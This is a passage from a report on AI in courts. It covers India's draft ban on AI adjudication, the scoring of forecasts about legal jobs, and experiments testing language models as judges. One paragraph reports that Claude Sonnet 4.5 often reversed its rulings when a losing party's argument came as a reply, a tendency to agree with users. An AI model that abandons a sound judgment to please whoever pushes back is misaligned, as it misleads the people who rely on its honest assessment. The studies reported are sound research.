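Abu Dhabi also automates some tasks without involving a judge. By June 2026 the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department's software was automatically processing certain court and enforcement requests and lifting restrictions on debtors once they had paid, according to Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026). Lifting a restriction after payment suits automation for much the same reasons as German tax assessment does.

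### India's draft ban

India has perhaps the strongest practical reason to automate judging, with more than 56 million cases waiting in its courts. But on 3 June 2026 its Supreme Court published draft regulations for comment that would forbid automated judging. The draft is based on "human primacy" and other principles (Supreme Court of India, *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public*, 2026).

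The draft would let courts use AI for legal research, drafting, translation and transcription. Lawyers could use it to prepare pleadings and evidence if they told the court. But nobody could use it to decide cases or predict bail outcomes, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*. The text quoted by the blogger rawveg (2026) in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* extends the ban to sentencing, assessing witnesses' credibility and every form of risk scoring. That would rule out the kind of score that judges in Dane County and Utah received. No authority could relax these prohibitions, although a later court or legislature could presumably replace the regulations.

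The court extended the consultation, and the High Court of Uttarakhand's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments by stakeholders* (2026) gives 15 July as the closing date. The rules were still a draft at that point, and they described what courts should allow rather than a system already in use.

A rule that lets AI draft judgments but not decide cases may be hard to enforce. A judge who asks a model for a draft has to either tell it which side wins or let it choose. If she lets it choose and then signs the draft, she has formally decided the case, but the model has done much of the deciding that the ban is meant to reserve for her.

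### Why the stories travel

Part of the explanation is that each story resembled something true. The table separates tasks the software does with little or no human involvement from work it prepares for a person.

| Place | Mostly automatic | Prepared for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Payment orders for undisputed debts | Draft judgments (planned) |
| China | Procedural questions in an online hearing | Draft judgments, recommended sentences, deviation warnings |
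| Abu Dhabi | Lifting restrictions after a debtor pays | Draft judgments and recommended decisions in some criminal cases |
| India (draft rules) | No deciding or sentencing | Research, translation and drafting |

The automatic tasks need very little judgment, and a person stays responsible for the tasks that need more. A headline about a "robot judge" implies that AI does the harder tasks on its own. The word "judge" invites this confusion because it can mean a person's legal office, the work of deciding, or a cartoon figure in a robe. Even careful publications can confuse these tasks. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, an article about a draft that forbids AI to adjudicate, said India was joining courts that have relied on AI for "adjudicatory and administrative functions".

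A government that wants a reputation for advanced technology also has little reason to correct a flattering exaggeration, and CGTN's headline suggests that China's state media were happy to encourage one. Estonia did issue a correction, because so many people kept asking about its robot judge. But a ministry's correction is much less interesting than a magazine's report of a robot judge, so later writers could easily find the report and miss the correction, especially if they relied on secondhand citations.

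### Scoring the announcements

The Estonian pilot is marked "not met" because 2019 ended without one. This applies only to the forecast as *Wired* and Legal Cheek reported it, since the ministry denies making such a plan. Kõve's remark can't be scored because he said only that he couldn't rule automation out.

Reports that China already had AI judges were false statements about the present, not forecasts. The Supreme People's Court did, however, set goals for 2025 and 2030. By 2025, courts were to have an "improved functional system" for using AI, which China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) presented as a requirement. Many courts had AI tools by then, but some were better equipped than others, and the goal is too vague to score. The 2030 goal, which includes significantly reducing judges' administrative workload, is not yet due.

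Abu Dhabi's forecast of a September start is marked "met", with two days to spare. It was easier to meet because the department that controlled the result made it only two months in advance. The full platform is due in stages over 18 months, so that part is still open.

India's draft and the Chinese court's statement that AI may never replace a judge get no mark, because they are rules, not predictions.

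## Forecasts about legal jobs

Before governments announced AI for particular courts, economists were already estimating which occupations computers could take over. The best-known estimate, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), gave American judges a 40% probability of "computerisation" and lawyers only 3.5%. Academics and consultants soon published other figures, from 13% of lawyers' hours to 39% of all jobs in the British legal sector. Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure the probability that an occupation could be computerised, while others measure a share of working hours or of jobs.

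### How Frey and Osborne got their numbers

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, used a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. It gave them 702 occupations to work with, and they proceeded in three steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each 1 or 0. A 1 meant that computers could do every task in the job, given enough data.
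2. For all 702 occupations, they looked up nine requirements that they expected to hold machines back. Three concerned physical work, such as manual dexterity, and two concerned creativity. The other four were social: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.
3. A program learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these requirements related to the labels. It then gave every occupation a score, *f*, and converted it into a probability.

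The conversion is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

so a score of zero means 50%. Working backwards from the results, lawyers scored about −3.3, judges −0.4 and paralegals 2.8.

| Occupation | Label given by hand | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | None | 0.06 |
| Judges and magistrates | 0 | 0.40 |
| Judges' law clerks | 1 | 0.41 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | None | 0.64 |
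| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 0.94 |

Frey and Osborne had given judges and their clerks opposite labels for whether their jobs could be automated, but the program rated the two jobs almost the same. The two researchers expected some disagreement, because they thought a few of their labels were probably wrong and wanted the program to correct them. It is at least as likely that the ratings were similar because the nine job requirements the program used leave out most of what a judge does. None of them covers weighing testimony, interpreting a statute or having the authority to bind the parties.

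The result for arbitrators supports the same conclusion. An arbitrator could hear the tile case much as the judge did, yet arbitrators got 6% and judges 40%. The arbitrators' figure is probably lower because the database groups them with mediators, whose job is to negotiate and persuade. Sports umpires, who also find facts and apply rules, got 98%.

Frey and Osborne tested the program a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it gave the first a higher probability about 89% of the time. By the same measure, the bail scores were right 64% to 73% of the time. But the program was checked only against the opinions of the people who had trained it, while the bail scores were checked against what defendants did.

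### A probability without a date

Frey and Osborne's 40% figure for judges is the chance that computers could do everything a judge does at some unspecified time, "perhaps a decade or two" away. It does not mean that 40% of judges will lose their jobs, or that computers will do 40% of a judge's work. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, and their estimate did not account for wages, regulation or public resistance.

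Joshua Lenon, of the legal software company Clio, told a conference that judges faced a 40.1% chance of being replaced by AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Will Tech Steal Judge Jobs?* (2015). Frey and Osborne had not made this claim about what courts will do.

A single 40% forecast could hardly be proved wrong, even with a deadline, because it allows for either result. All 702 forecasts could be checked together, but only with a deadline. Roughly nine in ten of the occupations rated at about 90% should be fully automatable by then. "A decade or two" would set the deadline at 2033 at the latest, but Frey and Osborne also declined to say how long any particular obstacle would last.

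One assumption in "The Future of Employment" has aged badly. "The Future of Employment" argued that computers could not fully take over lawyers' work without creative and social intelligence, and doubted that they would have either within a decade or two. As evidence, it noted that programs could not pass for human even in a typed conversation. Language models now converse and argue fluently in writing, and anyone who repeated the exercise would have to reconsider labelling lawyers' work as not automatable.

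### Susskind and the collapse of law firms

Richard Susskind, co-author of the Latent Damage System, has made some of the most quoted forecasts about lawyers. Gravett (2020), in *Is the Dawn of the Robot Lawyer upon us?*, cites Susskind's book *Tomorrow's Lawyers* for the claim that the legal world will change more in twenty years than in the previous two centuries. The book was first published in 2013, so the twenty years end in 2033 at the earliest. Even then, the forecast will be hard to judge because there is no agreed way to measure two centuries of legal change.

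In 2015 Susskind and his son Daniel forecast that machines would take over many of the professions' tasks, either working alone or with users who were not specialists. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, object that the Susskinds set their forecast in a "fully fledged, technology-based Internet society" and gave no date, so their argument "defies proof or refutation". They are right that it could never have been refuted, but it could still come true. It required machines to take over only "many" tasks, a fairly low bar, and this has probably happened now that people without legal training use language models to draft letters and explain contracts.

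Remus and Levy also quote the law professor Josh Blackman, who wrote in 2013 that AI would "in the not-too-distant future" make answering a legal question as simple as running a search. This forecast is marked "met", although that took about ten years and the answers sometimes include invented cases.

The gloomiest forecast of the period came from Jomati, a consultancy for law firms. Legal Futures reported it in 2014 under the headline *Artificial intelligence will cause “structural collapse” of law firms by 2030*. Jomati's own two claims were much weaker, and neither can be scored as right or wrong. It said that workplace robots "could reach the point of general production by 2030", and that the economic model of law firms was heading for a revolution or, "some might say", a structural collapse.

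Jomati was firmer about junior lawyers. It expected that each "bot" would eventually do the work of a dozen low-level associates and that firms would hire far fewer associates. It also saw that this would be a problem for firms, because they need to hire young lawyers to have experienced ones later. It is not yet clear whether this part of the forecast will prove right.

### How lawyers spend their time

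In 2011 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". The software sorted documents for lawsuits, and one system processed more than 570,000 in two days. Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist, wanted to know how much of lawyers' time this work had originally taken.

They obtained invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. They sorted the billed hours into 13 tasks and judged how far automation would reduce the time lawyers spent on each. The table lists six of the tasks and the share of billed hours each took up at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

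| Task | Expected effect of automation | Associates in first two years | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Strong | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | Moderate | 23.5% | 31.1% |
| Legal writing | Light | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Fact investigation | Light | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Advising clients | Light | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Court appearances and preparation | Light | 12.0% | 13.8% |

Document review was the only task they rated "strong", and it took up 4.1% of all lawyers' hours at these firms, compared with about 6% in 2012, before the software was in wide use. Clients had already insisted that firms send most of this work to cheaper contract lawyers, so there were few expensive lawyers left for the software to replace.

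These figures are also evidence against the idea that software mainly threatens beginners. New associates spent twice as large a share of their time as partners did investigating facts, which often means interviewing people. Remus and Levy thought this work would be hard to automate, even though it is easy enough for new lawyers to do.

They estimated that lawyers' total hours would fall by slightly more than 13% if firms adopted all the new technology at once, according to the ABA Journal's *Will technology create a lawyer 'jobs-pocalypse'?* Murphy reported that Levy thought about 2% a year was more realistic. Document review could account for at most 4.1 percentage points of the 13%, so most of the estimate depends on modest savings in other tasks.

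The estimate assumes that lawyers would do the same amount of work to the same standard. If they used the spare time to write better briefs, or if lower prices led clients to ask for more advice, hours would fall by less. The data also leave out lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the American profession, and the contract lawyers who were doing the document review.

Remus and Levy's rating for legal writing now looks much too cautious. They argued that programs that wrote sports reports and short legal memos did not mean automated briefs were coming soon. Language models can now draft a brief, although someone must check it for invented precedents. Moving legal writing into the "strong" group would raise that group's share of hours from 4.1% to 15.5% at the largest firms, and from 3.6% to 21.3% at the others. Partners and new associates spend about the same share of their time on writing,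 so both would be affected. Remus and Levy had warned that their approach assumed steady progress and might miss a sudden advance.

### Counting jobs in Britain

In February 2016 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that 39% of jobs in the British legal sector, or 114,000, had a high chance of being automated within 20 years, according to Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte Insight*. The source of the number was unclear. Legal IT Insider's *Comment* complained that the 39% appeared only in one diagram, which many readers couldn't follow.

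Deloitte estimated that technology had recently helped to eliminate more than 31,000 legal jobs, but that the sector as a whole had gained about 80,000, most of them better paid. Automating 114,000 jobs would therefore not necessarily reduce the sector's total employment by that number.

Deloitte also made forecasts with earlier dates, according to Legal Futures' *Law firms that fail to change “no longer sustainable” after 2020*. It said that firms that failed to prepare were likely to be "no longer sustainable" beyond about 2020, and that the profession would be "radically different in 10 years". Both dates have passed, but neither forecast can be scored because Deloitte didn't say what would count as failing to prepare or as radically different.

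The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, forecast that automation would "replace" 67,000 full-time jobs by 2038, the Law Society Gazette reported. That would leave 20% fewer jobs than if productivity had kept growing at its old rate. The figures imply about 268,000 full-time jobs in 2038, compared with 335,000 at the old rate. There were 291,000 in 2016, so the expected fall from that year is about 23,000. Counting jobs in 2038 won't be enough to check the 67,000, because the 335,000 is hypothetical.

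A later Law Society forecast is much easier to check. The society expected total legal employment to fall from 321,000 in 2017 to about 308,000 in 2027, according to a second report in the Law Society Gazette. It expected the number of lawyers to keep rising by around 2% a year and the number of legal secretaries to fall by two-thirds. If firms adopted AI quickly, it expected a further 22,000 jobs to be lost.

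This forecast largely continued an existing trend. British legal employment rose from 254,000 in 1998 to 345,000 in 2009, then fell to 329,000 by 2016 after the financial crisis, according to Legal Futures' *Legal sector to shed thousands of jobs in coming years*. The number of legal professionals more than doubled over a slightly longer period. There was one secretary for every two legal professionals in 1998, and the Law Society expected one for every 20 by 2027. Word processors and email had reduced the need for secretaries much more than the need for lawyers, and the forecasters assumed that the next technology would too.

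### Five percentages that don't conflict

McKinsey, another consultancy, estimated that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 23% of lawyers' time and 69% of paralegals' time, according to Legal IT Insider's *How much of what lawyers do can be automated*. These five estimates each use a different unit.

| Estimate | What it counts | Figure | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Chance that computers could do every task in an occupation | Lawyers 3.5% | No firm date |
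| McKinsey | Working time that existing technology could take over | Lawyers 23% | Not a forecast |
| Remus and Levy | Lawyers' hours saved if firms adopted everything available | 13% | No date for full adoption |
| Deloitte | Legal jobs with a high chance of automation | 39% | 2036 |
| Law Society | Legal jobs, compared with slower productivity growth | 20% fewer | 2038 |

Suppose a firm has 100 lawyers and new software saves each of them 13% of their hours. The firm could manage with 87 lawyers, or it could keep all 100 and take on more clients. Either way, Frey and Osborne would say that computers had not automated the occupation, because people still do some of its tasks. The software could also be capable of saving 23% of the lawyers' time, with the firm saving only 13% because it uses only some of the software's features.

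The British figures cover secretaries, clerks and office staff as well as lawyers, which helps explain why Deloitte's percentage is the highest. Readers can mistake a headline about "39% of legal jobs" for a claim about lawyers alone.

### Why the number of judges says little

The number of people employed is a tolerably good measure of automation for paralegals, because firms can stop hiring them when they need fewer. It is a bad measure for judges, because a legislature usually sets the number of judges, a budget has to fund them, and many can stay until they retire or die.

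The number of judges is a poor measure of how much legal judgment has been automated. If a court has funding for 100 judges, and software that drafts judgments lets each of them decide 600 cases a year instead of 400, the court still has 100 judges and the only visible change is a shorter queue. A government could cut the number to 90 to save money without using any software. A count of judges also would not have revealed Estonia's largely automatic payment orders.

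Automation could even increase the number of hearing officers. People who received false debts from Robodebt could appeal to a tribunal, so a bad program at the start of the process can create more work for the people who hear appeals.

Chief Justice Roberts's forecast that human judges will be around for a while could come true even if software did most of the work behind their decisions. Better measures of automation would be how many decisions are issued without a person's approval, how long judges spend on the rest, and how often they change a draft.

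### Two forecasts for the end of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has made the boldest current forecast with a date. In November 2026 it gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines such AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In law, those tasks would have to include most of what judges do, as well as research and drafting.

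Their evidence comes from AI research rather than law. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI is helping. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system would speed up progress on everything else.

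The least certain step in automating legal judgment is the last one, building a system that judges better than the best judges. A computer can often check immediately whether code runs, but people disagree about which side should have won a case. That makes it harder to train such a system and to show that it works.

The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Early in 2026 it found that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the pace its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted for 2025, and it later revised this to about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In August its forecasts were only slightly shorter than before. By November AI had progressed faster than those forecasts, and even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied. The group deserves credit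 for publishing these errors, but they suggest that its dates could easily move again.

A range of 35% to 65% can be given a Brier score, the squared error used earlier for court predictions, but it can't be marked "met" or "not met". If the event happens in time, a forecaster who said 65% scores 0.12 and one who said 35% scores 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed.

The predicted event will not have happened if, at the end of 2027, top experts still outperform every AI at a substantial share of white-collar work. Outperforming AI at one or two legal tasks would not be enough, because "virtually all" allows for exceptions. The forecast concerns capability, so it does not depend on whether judges are still in office. A government replacing its hearing officers with a cheap, inaccurate program would not count in the forecast's favour.

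The Law Society's forecast can be checked at about the same time. It will have been wrong if there are fewer lawyers than in 2017, or if firms still employ nearly as many secretaries as they did then. Both forecasts could be right, because machines could become better than lawyers at legal work in a year when Britain has more lawyers than ever.

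## Language models tested as judges

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test for whether a machine could take over a judge's work. A program and ten average judges decide the same ten cases and write opinions. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which came from the program. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, Volokh would consider the program good enough to decide cases.

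Volokh named the test after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who beat a steam drill and died of the effort. Henry's victory didn't help other workers, because the railway couldn't hire enough men like him and only needed a drill that beat its usual crew. Volokh likewise thinks a machine judge should have to match the average candidate for the job it would take. A program for the Supreme Court would therefore face a higher standard than one for a local trial court.

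Volokh chose persuasion as the test because a panel can say which opinion convinced it without first agreeing on what makes a decision right. By that test, a machine judge is not much harder to build than a machine advocate, because a program that can write a convincing brief for either side can also write an opinion for each possible result and adopt the most convincing one. He would first have the program draft opinions for a human judge, then let it decide cases once judges hardly ever needed to change its drafts.

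Persuasiveness is a poor test of fact-finding because an eloquent account of who caused the leak in the tile case may be false. Volokh therefore suggested testing fact-finding separately, using recordings of witnesses in cases where other evidence has established the truth.

He allowed that there might never be a program that could write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity, so his proposal was not a forecast and this report does not mark it. That doubt did not last long. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score in about the top tenth of test takers. A later re-analysis by Eric Martínez found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam, and that GPT-4 ranked considerably lower against first-time candidates, especially on the essays. GPT-4 still passed, but bar exams test whether somebody knows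 enough law to practise, not whether they can judge cases. Researchers soon began giving models cases to decide.

### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. It came from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied forces that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" towards the crimes.

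Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the participants received a real precedent that supported the conviction because it didn't require specific direction, and the other half received one that supported reversal because it did. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had joined a reconciliation commission after the war or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant, although a judge could perhaps have treated remorse as evidence of his intent.

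GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, too long for the model to read at once, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
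| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Most of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row, where precedent supported upholding the sympathetic defendant's conviction. GPT-4o always upheld it, while most of the judges did not. In the other rows, the model and the judges differ by at most 16 percentage points. Each row averages fewer than eight judges, so one or two votes could change these percentages a lot. The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when precedent favored him as when it didn't, which neither formalism nor realism would predict.

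GPT-4o followed precedent less strictly than the summary "GPT is a formalist" suggests. When precedent supported reversal, the model still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions. Posner and Saran suspect it learned from its training data that appeals courts usually uphold decisions. The precedents weren't binding, so departing from them was not necessarily a mistake.

Nobody mentioned sympathy in their reasons, including the judges it seems to have influenced. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its decisions, compared with 61% for the judges. The judges had only an hour, and three of them wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the result they had chosen, which GPT-4o never did.

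Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it replied that the defendant's efforts at reconciliation didn't reduce his guilt. When they asked it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time and gave policy arguments for the precedent. When they asked how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. The defendant's character affected the result only when they asked it to evaluate the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. They describe this effect as going the wrong way, because the model was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant.

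They also repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings. In 12 of these runs, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1. Several newer models could read the whole file, and a few of them did respond to sympathy, though not consistently.

### A road accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a much more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal. Spamann and Daniel Klerman had earlier given the same case to 61 federal judges. In it, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

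The experiment varied three things, producing eight versions of the case. The first was whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming follows a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota follows a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived at the time. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The third was which person was more sympathetic, based on details such as whether somebody worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs.

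In one version, the court is in South Dakota, the accident happened in Nebraska, both people lived in Kansas and Parker is the sympathetic one. The designed answer is reached as follows:

1. A court in South Dakota uses South Dakota's method for choosing between states' laws, so it looks for the most significant relationship.
2. Two earlier South Dakota decisions in the file applied the law of the state where both parties lived.
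3. Both people lived in Kansas when the accident happened. The driver has since moved to South Dakota, but what matters is where he lived at the time.
4. Kansas law therefore applies, and Parker receives $250,000.

GPT-5 chose Kansas in all 25 runs, but only two of the 11 judges who received this version did. The other nine would have given Parker the full $750,000.

Across the eight versions, GPT-5 reached the designed answer in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it in 52% of cases. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear, accurate and well written. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges, so the leaning towards a sympathetic party seen in the war crimes appeal did not recur.

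| Decision-maker | Share reaching the designed answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50%, but it was probably not guessing, because it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. It seems to have applied the law of the state where the parties lived, regardless of what the court's own law required. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90%, so the results did not improve with every release.

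Running one model repeatedly is closer to asking one judge the same question 200 times than to asking a group of judges. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 was reliable on this case, but it is little evidence about other cases.

### Whether the judges were wrong

The 52% figure is the share of judges who reached the answer that Klerman and Spamann had designed as correct, so any other answer counts as an error. Of the 13 judges who received the Wyoming version, where the law is a plain rule, 10 reached that answer, compared with 22 of the 48 who received the South Dakota version. The overall figure is low partly because far more judges received the South Dakota version.

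Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. The legal materials in the file allow a court to depart from the law of the shared home state for various reasons, possibly including the court's view that another state's law is better. One judge chose Kansas law for two people who had lived in Nebraska, because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. That is a defensible way to apply a standard, but the experiment counts it as an error.

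However, discretion doesn't explain all of the judges' departures. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that missed the designed answer, the judges looked at where the two people lived after the accident and so concluded that they lived in different states. GPT-4o made the same legal mistake in 12 of the 21 wrong decisions that Posner and Saran examined. GPT-5 avoided it, and wrote in one opinion that the driver's later move didn't affect the analysis.

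Some judges may also have disliked the cap. The designed answers would have applied it in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap both relied on a public policy exception. The numbers are too small to prove a general dislike of caps, but such a dislike would not be unusual, since 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the judges took part in the experiment but before GPT-5 did. After that ruling, choosing Kansas law in a real case would no longer have cut Parker's award. GPT-5 accepted the file's account of Kansas law, as the experiment required, but a real judge would need to notice that the account was out of date.

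The two legal systems also differ in more than one way. Wyoming applies a rule based on where the accident happened, while South Dakota applies a standard based on where people lived. If judges do better in Wyoming, the reason might be that rules are easier to follow or that judges find the place of the accident a more natural choice, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Most importantly, other people had already done much of the judge's work. An earlier judge had supposedly heard the evidence, found the facts and calculated the damages before falling ill. Both sides had written competent briefs, and the researchers had collected the relevant cases and statutes. If the experiment used the tile case, it would begin after the judge had decided who was telling the truth about the pipe. The experiment is therefore not Volokh's test of fact-finding, and it is not quite his test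 of legal reasoning either, because no panel compared the opinions without knowing who had written them.

### Hard cases and unstable answers

GPT-5's perfect score came from a case where the file supported one answer fairly clearly. Models have done much worse on cases that divide real judges. In a 2025 study described by Posner and Saran, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of legal disputes. The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and some did so on up to half of the questions.

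A human judge might also decide a close case differently on another day, but the judge must stand by the decision made, and the losing party can appeal it. If a model's answer changes from run to run, whoever runs it can keep trying until they get the answer they prefer.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model decides for the side with the better lawyer. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 model set-ups the facts of a case and one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and asked who should win.

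Because they assigned the sides at random, two advocates should each win about half their contests if the quality of the argument makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure how far the results depart from an even split:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 0.25. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when one advocate wins every contest.

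Every set-up was persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time. The table shows six of the set-ups. The second column shows how often the stronger advocate won in the most lopsided pairing. The third shows how often the winner changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides. The last shows how often the model gave its most common answer when it received no arguments.

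| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate won | Reversing the order changed the winner | Most common answer without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

*The last two columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

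GPT-5 nano did not hold firmly to its decisions, although it looks the least persuadable. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its answer more than half the time, so it apparently couldn't identify the better argument. When Suttle and Lillis showed it only an argument against its earlier decision, it reversed that decision 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. It reversed its decision in 11% of cases when the opposing argument came alone, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to the model's earlier decision. This looks like the tendency to agree with users that developers have had trouble removing. A court could avoid much of the problem by not letting a losing party argue with the model after it has ruled.

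A judge may sometimes be right to be influenced by the better advocate. Legal systems let parties argue because a good argument may bring out something the judge would have missed. The cases also had no agreed answer, so a model that favoured the stronger argument wasn't necessarily wrong. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content mattered as well as style, since advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case.

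The influence of the parties' order is harder to excuse, because the order has nothing to do with who should win. It changed even the best model's result in about one trial in nine. A court could reduce the problem by running each case through the model in both orders and sending it to a human judge if the answers differ.

### The order of the evidence

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether the order of evidence affects how a model judges guilt. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each contained evidence that the defendant was guilty and evidence that he was innocent, and the researchers varied which came first. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials. An earlier study had given the same cases to 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training.

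The people and both models gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last. The effect was about as strong in GPT-4o as in people, and much weaker in GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore did well on this point by Volokh's standard, which requires only average human performance, but the remaining effect would still disadvantage a defendant whose lawyer spoke first.

Asking for a provisional guilt rating halfway through also raised GPT-4o's final rating whichever part came first, but raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating part came last. This could matter in practice because a court might well use a model for an initial screening and again for a full decision.

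Bessis and colleagues tried to reduce these effects by telling the models to act as legal experts, to take their time, or to be ready to justify their ratings. None of the three instructions removed the effect of order. Telling GPT-4o to take its time reduced the effect somewhat, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing a full opinion would have helped.

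### Choosing between law and justice

Judges sometimes have to decide whether to apply a rule strictly when it would produce an unfair result. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how people and language models handle this in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people included judges, other legal professionals and members of the public. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

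People balanced legal rules against justice, but the models mostly followed whichever one the researchers told them to follow and disregarded the other. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than people.

This result is more troubling than GPT-5's strictness about the damages cap. A court could reasonably want a judge who always follows clear rules, or one who makes exceptions in extreme cases. With these models, whoever wrote the instructions would make much of that choice, and would in effect be setting judicial policy, perhaps without realising it.

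The models' decisions also varied less than people's, which seems to conflict with the unstable answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. The results probably differ because the questions did. A model told to follow a rule can give the same answer every time if the rule settles the case, but in close appeals, small influences can change the result much more easily. This resembles Hart's distinction between the settled core of a rule and its doubtful edge. The models seem very consistent in the core and less so at the edge, where judges most need to exercise judgment.

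### Posner's forecast

In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner said he was sceptical that AI would displace judges, as reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He thought judges were more likely to rely on AI tools behind the scenes, without always admitting it. This adoption forecast can't be scored because he gave no date, but his reasons can be tested against his own experiments.

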